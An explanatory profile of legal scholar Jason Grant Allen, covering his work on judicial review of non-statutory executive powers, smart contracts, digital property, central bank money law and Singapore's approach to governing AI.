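# Jason Grant Allen: legal scholar of technology, money and AI

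## Education, constitutional law and research posts, 2002–2022

Jason Grant Allen is an Australian-trained legal scholar who began in constitutional law and now writes mostly about technology, money and artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU) and directs its Centre for Digital Law. According to SMU's profile page, *Jason Grant Allen*, he became an associate professor there in August 2022 and director of the centre in 2024.

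### Tasmania, Augsburg and Cambridge

Allen studied law and German at the University of Tasmania from 2002 to 2007, spent an exchange semester in Graz, Austria, and took first-class honours in law. According to Singapore Management University's 2022 *Curriculum Vitae* for him, he passed the New York bar examination in 2008 and was admitted as an attorney there in 2009. That year he went to Augsburg, Germany, on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service for a master's degree (LLM) in international economic law. His thesis compared the rights of bondholders in Germany, the United States and Australia.

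Back in Hobart, he took a second LLM, this time by research, between 2010 and 2012 while teaching contract law and trusts at his old university. The Supreme Court of Tasmania admitted him as a lawyer in 2011, though Singapore Management University's *Jason Grant Allen* (2025), a CV, lists him as non-practising in Australia. His articles from these years cover German bond law, compulsory mineral leases in Tasmania, group consent in genetic research and workplace drug testing, with no obvious common thread. His research thesis, "Trust and Consent as Bases of Political Legitimacy", is closer to what he did next.

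In January 2013 Allen went to Cambridge on a Poynton Scholarship, worth about £90,000 over three years, to write a doctorate in public law. SMU dates the degree to 2017, but the *GBZ Annual Report 2021* of the Centre for British Studies, the Berlin institute where he later worked, gives 2016. His supervisor was the constitutional theorist T.R.S. (Trevor) Allan. Adams (2018) explains in *Ultra Vires revisited* that Allan thought theories of judicial review dwelt too much on concepts and too little on moral foundations. His student's work nevertheless relies heavily on concepts. The two examiners were Mark Elliott, whose own theory Allen later singled out for criticism, and Denis Galligan of Oxford.

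### Where courts get their authority over government

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted within its legal powers. A body that exceeds those powers acts *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". If an Act of Parliament allows a council to license taxis and the council uses it to license street musicians, a judge will hold the musicians' licences invalid because the Act doesn't cover them. But judges also overturn decisions on grounds that the Act doesn't mention, such as an official's refusal to hear the person affected, and British public lawyers argued for years about what entitles judges to do so.

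One camp argued that because Parliament is sovereign, judges must be enforcing limits that it intended, even if it never stated them. The other replied that judges apply principles of good administration that they have developed themselves as part of the common law (the law that grows out of court decisions). In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Constitutional Authority and Judicial Review: A Common Law Theory of Ultra Vires*, Allen writes that the debate petered out and left "a kind of consensus by default" around a modified form of the first view. Elliott had written the leading version, which holds, roughly, that Parliament legislates on the understanding that officials will respect the rule of law, and leaves judges to work out what that requires.

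Allen reopened the argument through non-statutory executive powers, which government exercises without an Act of Parliament conferring them. The best-known ones belong to the Royal Prerogative, the historic powers of the British Crown, such as making treaties. Ministers and civil servants also do routine things, often without a statute authorising them, such as leasing offices, hiring staff, making voluntary payments to disaster victims, publishing information and keeping lists. In 1992 the public lawyer Bruce Harris called this a "third source" of governmental authority, alongside statute and prerogative. Such powers pose a problem for the view that judicial review rests on what Parliament intended, because it is hard to see which intention a judge could be enforcing when Parliament never granted the power.

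In the introduction to his later book, *Non-Statutory Executive Powers and Judicial Review*, Allen traces how courts came to review such powers. Since the *Case of Proclamations* in 1611, courts had decided whether a prerogative power existed and how far it reached, but had not reviewed how the Crown used it. They began to do so in the mid-1980s with *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service*. By the late 2000s the House of Lords was applying the "ordinary principles" of review to legislation that ministers had made for an overseas territory under the prerogative. In the two *Miller* cases over Brexit, the Supreme Court stopped ministers from starting the withdrawal from the European Union without an Act in 2017, and held the suspension of Parliament unlawful in 2019. It is now settled that courts may review these powers, but Allen writes that it is difficult to explain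 why.

His thesis starts with what the philosopher John Searle and the legal theorist Neil MacCormick call institutional facts. Such facts, for example that a piece of paper is money or that a particular woman is the Home Secretary, hold only because people accept rules that make them so. Allen argues that constitutional authority is also of this kind, so it is subject to whatever limits are in the rules that create it. He concludes that judicial review has only a contingent link with what Parliament intended, and that review for acting *ultra vires* therefore also reaches the Crown's non-statutory powers. He also concludes that Parliament, as an institution created by rules, has limited powers, which courts might police in appropriate cases.

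The last conclusion is by far the most contentious, since the orthodox British view is that Parliament can make or unmake any law. The book that grew out of this research is about the executive, and its three stated aims do not depend on Allen's conclusion about Parliament. They are to clarify the terminology, explain how review applies to non-statutory powers and justify the courts' role.

### The Crown as an office

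The thesis had to explain who holds these powers. In British law the nominal holder is the Crown, a notoriously hard term to define, which can mean the monarch, the government or the state. Whether a minister can sign a contract for the Crown may then depend on whether one thinks of it as a human being, a corporation or a stand-in for the political community.

Allen proposes treating the Crown as an office, a lasting institutional position that one person after another occupies. The office is separate from each of them, and he argues that lawyers should treat it as an actor in its own right. He tried out the idea in a talk at Oxford in November 2017. The University of Oxford's *The Crown, Her Majesty's Government, and the Commonwealth* (2017) advertised the talk as a case for reviving the concept of office in public law, where people now tend to think of officials as employees. He published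 the full version the next year in the *Cambridge Law Journal* as "The Office of the Crown".

The article asks what use five old doctrines about the Crown still have. Medieval and Tudor lawyers held that the king had two bodies, one mortal and one political. They also classed the Crown as a "corporation sole", a legal person that consists of one office-holder at a time. They said that the king can do no wrong, and that high public offices are "emanations" of the Crown. Allen argues that these four doctrines make reasonable sense when read as claims about an office. For example, the maxim that the king can do no wrong can be about which acts count as the Crown's, rather than about whether the king is infallible. Allen would drop the fifth doctrine, that the Crown is one and indivisible, because Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom each have a Crown and the law has to be able to tell them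 apart.

This last point partly reflects where Allen comes from. In the book he recommends viewing English law from a "colonial" perspective, because federation forced Australian and Canadian judges to deal with lawsuits between states, or between a state and the federal government. He thinks people in Britain still fudge such questions.

### What an office implies for the limits of power

The book, which Cambridge University Press published in 2022, develops this into a theory of judicial review. Its sixth chapter, *Public Law as the Law of Public Offices*, describes an office as a stable social role, close to an artificial legal person, whose occupant acts for the political community as a whole. Rules of competence give the office its powers and set their limits. Rules of conduct govern how, and for what purposes, the office-holder may use those powers. Both kinds of rule may come from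 statute or common law, but common law rules of conduct always apply, whatever the source of the power.

An official who exceeds a rule of competence has not performed an official act, so the result is a nullity. If the official has the power but breaks a rule of conduct, the act is valid unless a court sets it aside.

Allen's recurring example is a government list of suspected terrorists. An official, Sally, adds a man's name to the list, though no Act of Parliament provides for it. On one traditional view, a public-law court has little to examine, because nothing forbids keeping a list and the Crown, as a legal person, is as free to keep one as anyone else. The man could sue if the list libelled him, much as he could sue a neighbour.

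Allen would begin with a more naive question: why is Sally's typing an act of the government at all, when the same typing at home would be hers alone? Some rule must make her act count as the Crown's, and in public administration, he says, such rules are always legal ones. A court can therefore ask whether the common law gives her office the competence to keep such a list. If it does not, the entry is void as an official act. If it does, the judge might then ask whether Sally had evidence, whether she used the list for a proper purpose, or whether fairness required her to hear the man first. If her conduct failed on one of these grounds, the entry would stand until the court quashed it.

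It follows that government does not have the ordinary freedom of a private person. Every official act needs a rule that authorises it, and that rule sets the limits of the power. In the fourth chapter, *A Unified Category of 'Non-Statutory Executive Powers'*, Allen concludes that the "third source", as most writers understand it, is not a separate category, because for the purposes of review there is no difference between a treaty power and the power to rent an office. In the chapter *The Common Law Theory of Ultra Vires*, he calls the resulting position a "common law ultra vires theory". It combines the first camp's idea that review is about the limits of powers with the second camp's idea that judges do not need Parliament's permission to enforce those limits.

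In the book, Allen also criticises the sharp line that English judges drew between judicial review and private lawsuits in the 1980s, above all in *O'Reilly v Mackman*. By his account, progressive lawyers had wanted a distinct public law to keep up with the welfare state. They got it just as governments began to outsource services to companies, and it then shielded those mixed arrangements from the courts. Allen wants to restore some of the older doctrine, including a stricter distinction between void and voidable acts.

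### Points in dispute

Published reviews of the book are hard to find, so the writers Allen answers are the best guide to what is contested. He answers them most briskly in a 2019 blog symposium, *Showcase–New Directions in Administrative Law Theory*.

Adam Perry had already argued against the view that the Crown may do whatever nobody has prohibited, pointing out that the lack of a prohibition does not show that the Crown is able to do something. Allen agrees, but he rejects Perry's solution, which was to distinguish common law powers from "administrative powers" that are not legal powers. If only legal rules can turn a person's act into the Crown's, there can be no administrative powers of this kind.

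Timothy Endicott went further than Perry and described the prerogative as doing good without a rule. On this view, an official could act lawfully for the public welfare even if no law authorised the act. Allen found the distinction between "lawful" and "legal" unconvincing. He was also uneasy with Endicott's suggestion, in connection with the first *Miller* case, that the government's democratic credentials might equal or exceed Parliament's. He conceded that the dispute is old and that reasonable people will continue to disagree about it.

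A defender of Harris could reply that he was mainly asking whether there is lawful authority for what the executive does, and that one can think there is without having a theory of what sort of "power" is involved. Allen also has to explain how attribution would set limits. A rule could attribute to the Crown everything that Sally does at her desk, yet do little to settle which lists she may keep. In practice, a judge would have to work out the boundaries of an unwritten competence. Allen criticises the common law camp for relying on judges' outcome-based discretion, but it is not clear that judges would have much less of it under his own approach. His partial answer is that they would at least be arguing about a particular office and what it is for. He also grants that treating an excess of power as a nullity raises hard questions about who is liable when an official does wrong.

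Allen describes the book as the first on its subject in English law. Amanda Sapienza had already published an Australian counterpart, *Judicial Review of Non-Statutory Executive Action*, in 2020. She examines how far Australian principles of judicial review can apply to executive action that has no statutory basis. Australian appeal courts have accepted such review in "appropriate" cases but have not made clear which cases those are.

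### London, Berlin and the visiting posts

By the time the book came out, Allen had spent five years working largely on other things. In 2016 and 2017 he was judicial assistant, a post much like an American law clerk's, to Sir Geoffrey Vos. Vos was then Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales and headed the division that hears much of the country's business and property litigation. Allen thanked Vos, among others, in a 2018 article on smart contracts, one of his first on technology.

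Allen went to Berlin in August 2017 on a two-year fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, based at Humboldt University's Centre for British Studies. He held a research post at Osnabrück's European Legal Studies Institute over the same period. From 2020 to 2022 he was a senior research fellow at the Berlin centre, where he led a project with Gerhard Dannemann on the monetary lawyer F.A. Mann. The German Research Foundation gave the project €620,000. Humboldt University of Berlin's *Jason Grant Allen* dates the project from January 2020 to September 2023.

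Several shorter appointments overlapped with these. He worked quarter-time at Queen Mary University of London in 2019 and 2020, studying how lawyers and economists understand money. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Jason Grant Allen, LL.M.* lists a senior fellowship from September to December 2019 in a research group on trust in distributed environments, where he studied the legal status of cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of Cambridge's business school, made him a research affiliate in 2019, and he later taught on its course in financial technology and regulation.

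He also kept up ties with Australia through visiting fellowships at two universities, but SMU's documents give different dates for both. For the fellowship at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) law faculty, the 2022 CV gives 2018 to 2020, the 2025 CV gives 2018 to 2019, and the current profile gives only 2018. An end date of 2018 is unlikely, because the Weizenbaum Institute listed UNSW among his affiliations in late 2019. For the Australian National University fellowship, the 2022 CV gives June 2022 to June 2023, while the later documents give only 2022.

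Allen continued to do some work on constitutional law. In 2021 he was planning a joint project in Berlin with the political theorist Patricia Springborg on sovereignty and the "jurisprudence of office", and in February 2025 he presented on the concept of office to public lawyers in Ottawa. But his next jobs after 2021 were in technology law. In March 2022 he became a half-time founding partner of the digital-law firm Stirling & Rose, and that August he took up the Singapore professorship, at first also half-time.

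## Smart contracts, digital property and money, 2018–2026

Allen's work on technology remained connected to constitutional law. In his doctorate he had treated offices and money as things that exist because people accept the rules that create them. From 2018 he asked similar questions about contracts written partly in code, coins that exist only as ledger entries, and the money that central banks create.

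### Contracts written partly in code

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, usually with no single operator. Enthusiasts in the 2010s expected these programs to replace ordinary contracts and much of contract law. They reasoned that if the program always performs, nobody can break the contract and nobody needs a court.

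In "Wrapped and Stacked", a 2018 article in the *European Review of Contract Law*, Allen described a smart contract as an attempt to record promises in language that people can read and machines can run. He thought the formal language mattered as much as the automatic performance. A written clause can allow for "reasonable delay" and leave the parties to argue about the details later, but a programmer has to put in a number.

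Allen placed smart contracts in a longer line of "contractware", devices that embody and perform contracts. *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) illustrates the idea with the chip in a credit card. The chip moves money at the till, but the agreements between the bank, the cardholder and the shop determine who owes what. Allen saw one difference in blockchain programs, which can transfer an asset such as a digital coin directly because the asset is immaterial.

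Allen calls the whole arrangement the "contract stack", after the layers of software that work together in a computer. The layers include what the parties said to each other, the written text, the code, and the legal rules that bind them regardless of what they wrote. *Wrapped and Stacked* (Allen 2022), a revised version of the article, adds default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. He argues that in most cases a conventional written contract will "wrap" the code, and a national legal system will surround both. A judge should therefore read the layers together.

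In an example that is not Allen's own, a Tasmanian exporter sells $50,000 worth of chilled salmon to a restaurant group in Singapore. The buyer locks the price in a program that pays the seller as soon as the port's data feed shows that the container has arrived. Under the written terms, the buyer owes nothing if the fish has been above 4°C for more than an hour. The refrigeration fails and the fish spoils, but the program still pays the seller because the container has arrived.

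If the contract is a stack, the code governs how payment happens and the written terms govern when it is due. No payment was due under those terms, so the buyer can sue to get the money back, whereas the seller would have earned it if the code were the whole contract. The court can order the seller to repay the same amount without rewriting the blockchain. If the parties had agreed in writing that the program's output was final, the buyer would probably lose, unless a mandatory rule of law overrode that clause.

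### "Transactional scripts" and conflicts between layers

Allen now prefers the term "transactional script" to "smart contract". Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist, and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar, introduced the term in a 2020 article that builds on Allen's stack. They define a transactional script as persistent software on a public blockchain that changes the agreed state of the ledger when someone runs it as part of an exchange.

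In *Smart Legal Contracts*, slides for a seminar at the Law Society of Tasmania, Allen (2023) adopted the title's term because smart contracts are "neither smart, nor contracts". A script may express a term of a legal contract, perform one, or do both, but there may also be no contract at all. He told the lawyers to think of a "smart clause" instead. He also preferred "stack" to the popular "paper wrapper" because spoken assurances and the surrounding law can matter as well as the document and the code.

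The 2018 article gives less guidance on what a court should do when the layers conflict. Allen pointed out that programmers choose some features of code for technical reasons, such as compactness, so it is risky to infer the parties' intentions from them. He suggested that courts might have to adapt their rules of interpretation but, as Cohney and Hoffman note, did not say how.

Their own answer is that the stack includes every communication of intent the parties shared, including code, and that judges should try to reconcile the parts. If a company selling digital tokens promises in its prospectus that the founders cannot cash out early, the promise should bind them even if the code contains no such restriction. If the prospectus does not mention changes to the tokens but the public code lets the company alter them, a court might conclude that buyers accepted this. Mismatches of the first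 kind are common. In an earlier audit of token sales, Cohney, Hoffman and two co-authors could not find the promised restrictions in the code of 25 out of 36 projects.

Giving code this much weight seems reasonable between professional traders, but it is harder to justify in contracts with ordinary buyers, very few of whom can read code.

Singapore's courts faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, though the software in that case ran on a centralised trading platform. In April 2017 a fault at the Quoine exchange allowed B2C2's trading program to complete seven trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and the court held it to them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known or intended when writing the software, and found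 no such knowledge. The appeal court upheld the judgment in 2020. Cohney and Hoffman think the court got it mostly right, but doubt that its method will work for more complex software, which may have no single programmer.

More fundamentally, Allen thinks code can't replace the rest of the stack because meaning depends on context. His example in the 2023 slides is "I'm gonna kill you", which means one thing in a game and another in a fight. English courts already read contracts in context. In a 1997 case, Lord Hoffmann said that a document means what the parties would reasonably have been understood to mean, even if they used the wrong words. Allen added that computers are bad at this kind of interpretation and that the problem would be hard to fix. Language models have since become far better at using context, but a script on a blockchain still does only what its code specifies.

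He was open to automating contracts. The same slides describe law as yet to have its "Excel moment", the arrival of a drafting tool that would do for lawyers what the spreadsheet did for accountants. Lawyers still mostly check by hand whether clauses conflict.

Allen and Peter Hunn also edited a 513-page collection on this subject, *Smart legal contracts* (2022), for Oxford University Press. Hunn had founded the Accord Project, which develops open standards for contracts that computers can process. His earlier article, *Smart Contracts as Techno-Legal Regulation* (2019), describes a smart legal contract as a valid contract that exists at least partly in a form a computer can run. Such a contract can also track its own state, such as which payments are outstanding.

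The contributors include judges, practitioners and computer scientists, and some are more enthusiastic than Allen. Justice Stephen Estcourt, who wrote a chapter, launched the book in Hobart in April 2023. In his speech, reproduced in the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Law Society CPD Presentation on Smart Contracts* (2023), he said that smart contracts could do away with paper contracts and complicated enforcement. He also described Kleros, an online arbitration service that draws jurors at random from people who have deposited tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose part of their deposit. That may be good enough for a quarrel over a cheap website, but it rewards jurors for guessing what other jurors will say, which could be quite different from reading the contract correctly when a dispute depends on the background to a deal.

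### Coins as property

Smart contracts often move digital coins, but it is not obvious that anyone can own these coins. Ownership matters if, for example, an exchange holding customers' coins goes bankrupt. Customers who still own their coins can usually take them back, while those with only a contractual claim must share what is left with the other creditors.

English law traditionally divides personal property into two kinds, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *what sort of property is a cryptoasset* explains. Things in possession are physical objects, such as a bicycle. Things in action are rights that the holder can enforce against somebody in court, such as a bank balance. A bitcoin is neither, because there is nothing to hold and no issuer to sue. This became a serious problem because Lord Justice Fry had said in 1885 that "The law knows no tertium quid between the two", a dictum that City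 AM's *Law Commission final report on digital assets* quotes. "Tertium quid" means a third thing.

Most of the debate at the time was about whether digital coins are commodities, securities or money. In *Property in digital coins*, Allen (2019) argues that lawyers first have to explain how anyone can own an incorporeal object. He thinks no legal system had done so adequately. Banknotes and old-fashioned share certificates are also valuable for something other than their paper, but the paper gave lawyers a physical object to which they could apply property law. Digital coins never had a paper form, and bank money and modern securities no longer have one, so the problem is not peculiar to bitcoin.

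Allen argues that documents help to create incorporeal objects and keep them in existence, so the task is to explain how a packet of data can do the same. He compares English law with German law, where the difficulty is at least as great because the Civil Code defines things as corporeal objects. He proposes a new category of property, which he calls long overdue.

One objection to treating cryptocurrency as property is that a coin is just data, and the law does not normally treat information as property. A coin differs from an ordinary file, however, because copying the data does not let two people spend the same coin. In June 2024, Jackman (2024), a judge, listed the objection in *Is Cryptocurrency Property?* among the questions that Australian courts had yet to face in substantive proceedings, and also asked whether the policy issues were too great for courts to settle alone.

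Kelvin Low makes the main argument against a new category. He thinks its supporters have overlooked earlier debates about a third kind of property and the law's experience with patents. In his view, the law can treat cryptoassets as things in action, and lawyers should spend their time on what rights the holder has. This is a good point, because putting coins in a new category does not by itself settle whether an innocent buyer of stolen coins may keep them. The drawback is that if a thing in action no longer has to be a claim against anyone in particular, the term covers almost everything that isn't physical.

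Courts have mostly accepted that coins are property, often without settling which kind. In New Zealand's *Cryptopia* case of 2020, which concerned a failed exchange, Justice Gendall held that the coins were intangible personal property and could be held on trust. The question is easier in French law, which already accepts ownership of incorporeal things. In a French dispute over a "hard fork", a split in a blockchain that produces a second set of coins, the court classified bitcoins as incorporeal movable property and awarded the new coins to whoever had held the old ones at the time of the split (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024).

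Law reformers in England took a position closer to Allen's. The Law Commission's *New recommendations for reform and development of the law on digital assets*, which accompanied its final report in 2023, called for legislation to confirm a third category of property. Parliament responded with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025. As Law.asia's *Cryptocurrencies and property* explains, courts may now recognise property rights in things outside the two old categories.

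The Act is very short and does not declare that any particular asset is property. *Beyond Thing 1 and Thing 2* (2026), in the *Financial Remedies Journal*, praises this restraint and cites the Law Commission's view that a fixed statutory definition would suit the subject badly. The law now has room for the category Allen wanted, but judges still have to work out what makes a piece of data an object, which was the harder part of his article. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Christopher Bathurst Prize 2025 Winning Entry* (2025) agrees that cryptocurrencies fit neither traditional category, but finds existing law largely adequate with some targeted adjustments.

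### The Asian reports and UNIDROIT

Allen led a project on cryptoassets and property law at the Asian Business Law Institute in Singapore. *Cryptoassets and Property Law (Singapore edition)*, the first report, came out in November 2022. The 84-page report covers how Singapore's courts had dealt with cryptoassets, the gaps in case law and statute, and how to fill them. A supplement, *Cryptoassets and Property Law (common law edition)* (Allen, 2023), followed in April 2023 and covers case law from Australia, India, Malaysia and New Zealand. An edition on civil law systems came out in March 2024. The institute's pages for the first two list Allen as the author, while Singapore Management University (2025) credits all three to him with Ankur Gupta, Catherine Shen and Mark Fisher.

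His 2022 CV from Singapore Management University lists him as a member, from 2020, of the digital assets working group at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts model rules of private law. The CV does not specify which parts of the resulting Principles he drafted, if any, and the entry is missing from his 2025 CV. The 2022 CV also lists him as a member of UNIDROIT's group on enforcement, and in June 2022 he spoke at one of its workshops about English court remedies for digital assets.

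Allen also translated Christian von Bar's *Foundations of Property Law* (Oxford University Press, 2023). Von Bar, a German comparative lawyer, tries to define what can be an object of property rights across the legal systems of the European Union and the United Kingdom. In *(Digital) Things as Objects of Property Rights*, Held (2025) reviews von Bar's definition against the UNIDROIT Principles and the English debate about cryptoassets.

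### How law creates money

Allen's work on money began with a 2018 policy paper, "Virtual Currencies in the Eurosystem", which he wrote with Rosa Lastra, a professor of banking law at Queen Mary University of London. The European Parliament's economic committee had commissioned it for its July hearing with the president of the European Central Bank. He and Lastra later wrote about the border between the physical world and cyberspace as a problem for financial regulation.

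His most substantial article in this area, *The Law of Central Bank Reserve Creation* (Bateman and Allen, 2021), is about how central banks get the power to create official money. His co-author, Will Bateman, is a legal scholar at the Australian National University. The article went online in October 2021 and appeared in print in the *Modern Law Review* in March 2022.

Central bank reserves are the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. If a customer of one bank pays £100 to a customer of another, the central bank can settle the payment by moving £100 of reserves between the two banks' accounts. It can also create reserves. When it buys a £1 million bond from a bank, it credits the bank's account with £1 million of new reserves. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks did this on a very large scale in a policy called quantitative easing (QE).

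Bateman and Allen argue that the law behind these operations is very obscure, and that it is just as unclear how law distributes constitutional authority over money. In the first of three steps, they explain to lawyers what reserves are for.

In the second step, Bateman and Allen look for the legal basis of reserve creation in the dollar, euro and sterling systems. The Federal Reserve may buy US government debt only in the open market, and the EU treaties forbid the European Central Bank from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. In both systems, new money therefore reaches the economy through banks and investors.

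This leads to the third step, the constitutional claim. The state has authority over money, but Bateman and Allen argue that the legal structure of central banking channels that authority through parts of the financial system. They test this claim on two reform proposals. One is "QE for the people", under which a central bank would give new money to households or spend it on public projects. The other is a central bank digital currency, which in some versions would let the public hold central bank money electronically, as only banks and a few other institutions can now.

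Both proposals would change who receives new public money and on what terms, although they sound like technical changes to monetary policy. For example, a power to buy bonds, which is an exchange, doesn't obviously include a power to pay every household, which is a gift. In his book on the executive, Allen similarly asks which rule makes a civil servant's act an exercise of public power, and how far that rule goes.

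Central banks arguably act first in a crisis and settle the legal questions later. The European Central Bank began large purchases of government bonds in 2015, and Germany's constitutional court was still ruling on them in 2020. This limits how much the law can do in the short run, but it also suggests that someone should have worked out the legal basis beforehand.

*Central Bank Money* (Kumhof, Allen and colleagues, 2020), a more radical paper, came out of a project on how lawyers and economists understand money. It starts with a £10 note, which is a promise by the Bank of England to pay £10. The Bank can keep that promise only by handing over another £10 note. Kumhof and colleagues conclude that treating central bank money as a debt is a leftover from the gold standard, and that it is legally unlike the money in a commercial bank account. In an earlier version of the paper, they asked whether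 central bank money was a debt of the nation or a "stake in the nation". However, central banks pay interest on many reserves, which must look a lot like debt to the banks that hold them.

### Bitcoin, F.A. Mann and the handbooks

In *Menger or Marx?* (2023), listed on Allen's CV as "The Political Ontology of Bitcoin", Tully Rector and Allen ask whether Bitcoin is money and whether it frees people from state-controlled money. Bitcoin's supporters often appeal to the Austrian school of economics, whose founder, Carl Menger, held that money arises without a government when traders settle on whichever commodity is easiest to exchange.

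Rector and Allen reply that the supporters' claims have more in common with Karl Marx's theory of monetary value. For instance, the familiar argument that bitcoins are valuable because producing them takes costly computation resembles Marx's idea that value comes from labour. If they are right, Bitcoin inherits the weaknesses of Marx's theory, and they think these may undermine the case for Bitcoin as a valid way to resist the state's monetary authority. Someone who values Bitcoin only because it is scarce and hard to confiscate could accept most of this argument and still hold it as an asset.

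As part of this work, Allen and Gerhard Dannemann led a historical project in Berlin on F.A. Mann, who fled racial persecution in Berlin for London and published *The Legal Aspect of Money* in 1938. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, the book substantially shaped monetary law in the Commonwealth, and the project also examined how conventional theory applies to new technology. Mann tied money to the authority of the state, so privately issued digital coins are hard to fit into his theory.

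The project led to *FA Mann: The Lawyer and His Legacy*, which Allen and Dannemann edited for Oxford University Press in 2024. Allen contributed a chapter on writing about Germany's lost Jewish lawyers, a subject he had first taken up in 2015. He also co-wrote a chapter with Lastra and Emilia Buccella on Mann's influence in Latin America.

In February 2025 Singapore Management University listed two more Oxford volumes as under contract and forthcoming in 2026. Allen was to edit the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Assets and the Law* with Hunn, Simon Gleeson and Eva Micheler, and the *Oxford Handbook of Monetary Law* with Bateman and Seraina Grünewald.

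## Singapore and the governance of AI, 2022–2026

From August 2022 Allen divided his time between Singapore Management University (SMU) and the Australian law firm Stirling & Rose, where he had already begun to work on AI policy. According to his 2022 SMU CV, he and six co-authors made a submission to the Australian government in May 2022 on regulating AI and automated decisions. His February 2025 SMU CV does not list the firm. By then he was running a research centre and teaching equity and trusts.

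### From CAIDG to the Centre for Digital Law

The first centre Allen ran was the Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG). In June 2018 Singapore's government announced an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, and wanted research to support the council's work. SMU's law school won a grant of S$4.5 million from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries. According to Singapore Management University (2018), the centre opened that September under the law dean, Goh Yihan. It planned eight projects on subjects including trust in AI, data protection, automated vehicles, the labour force and intellectual property.

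Mark Findlay, the deputy director, became director in January 2020 and set up a network called the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia. Allen probably succeeded him on 1 January 2023, the date that Lee Pey Woan, the next dean, gave when she announced the handover as it happened in *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*. Allen's SMU profile gives the same date, but his 2025 CV lists him as director from 2022. Findlay stayed for another year as a research fellow.

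In 2024 the law school merged CAIDG with its Centre for Computational Law, which dated from 2020. That centre's main project was a S$15 million programme to develop L4, a programming language for writing laws and contracts, according to its *Bridging computer science and law*. The merger combined research on how law should govern software with attempts to write law as software. Allen had worked on both in his research on smart contracts.

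Allen became director of SMU's new Centre for Digital Law (CDL), with Liu Han-Wei as his deputy. CDL groups its research under the digital economy, digital society and digital government, and has a separate laboratory for computational work. Its *Research Clusters* presents "digital law" as an approach more than a field, concerned with how abstract principles become concrete rules and practices. Most of Allen's writing on AI in Singapore is about this move from principles to rules and practices.

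CDL also hosts many events. In March 2025 Allen interviewed the EU commissioner Michael McGrath on stage (Singapore Management University, *SMU Yong Pung How School of Law Yearbook 2024*). In the same month SMU signed a cooperation agreement with the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank. Allen said the agreement followed several years of informal collaboration (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). Later that year Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court gave a lecture on applying public law to automated government, a subject that combines Allen's two main fields. Sales (2025) cites Allen's article on Singapore in a footnote to a speech.

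The largest event was the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), which came to Asia for the first time in June 2026. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)* (2026) puts attendance at more than 250. One keynote speaker, Ken Satoh, proposed using a language model to extract rules and facts from legal texts and Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic, to reason from them. People can then check each step of the reasoning, although the model may still extract the wrong rule. Justice Aidan Xu, who oversees innovation in Singapore's courts, spoke about the promise and risks of AI for judges.

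Some partners of the SMU Centre for Digital Law (CDL) have a commercial interest in what it studies. The centre lists a series on AI and intellectual property supported by Google, and a 2026 copyright seminar held with Alibaba. Such arrangements are common in technology law. IMDA's part in funding CAIDG is also relevant because Allen's main article on AI policy assesses IMDA's rules. The Ministry of Education supported that article with a grant.

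### Governing AI without an AI law

Allen, Jane Loo of CDL and Jose Luis Luna Campoverde of SMU's computing school published *Governing intelligence* in January 2025. They examined Singapore's official documents on AI as a whole and compared its approach with those of other countries. They found no general AI law in Singapore and no sign that one was coming soon, whereas the European Union had just adopted its AI Act, which sets binding rules across the economy.

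Singapore uses what they call, following the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and his co-authors, "quasi-regulation". The government tries to influence what companies do without making formal rules that bind them. The central document is IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework, which came out in 2019, with a second edition in 2020. It has two principles. Decisions made with AI should be transparent, explainable and fair, and AI should be "human-centric". To put these into practice, a company should

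- decide who inside it is accountable for the system;
- choose how much human involvement a decision needs, given how likely and how severe the harm could be;
- check its data and algorithms for bias;
- tell the people affected how it uses AI, and give them a way to respond.

IMDA added a self-assessment guide and a collection of examples. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems. IMDA designed the toolkit to fit several sets of principles, including those of the EU and the OECD, and it contains no ethical standards of its own. A company that sells in several markets might therefore not have to start again in each one. A foundation with industry members has managed the toolkit since 2023.

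For finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, published its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It then worked with a consortium of 31 financial institutions on Veritas, a toolkit in which a bank completes a questionnaire and receives an assessment report. The first release, in 2022, covered only fairness, and the second added the other three principles a year later.

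In May 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation issued another framework, for generative AI. Its nine parts cover topics such as incident reporting, security and ways to show where content came from. One proposal is that developers disclose their training data, test results and safety measures in a standard format, so that customers can compare models. Another is to consider no-fault insurance, which would compensate people harmed by AI without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

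Ordinary law also applies. A person harmed by AI can sue for negligence or breach of contract, and Singapore has statutes on the sale of goods and on personal data. But Allen and colleagues note that the country has no product liability law. Someone injured by a faulty AI product they did not buy would therefore usually have to prove negligence.

### Whether other countries could copy it

Allen and colleagues think the approach may appeal to other governments, partly because a general AI law is very hard to write. Legislators have to define AI precisely enough for courts to apply the definition, and the long struggle over the EU's AI Act showed how difficult that is. Another reason is that Singapore is small and imports most of its technology, so it has a lot to lose from rules that clash with those of the United States, the EU or China. Many of its neighbours are in a similar position.

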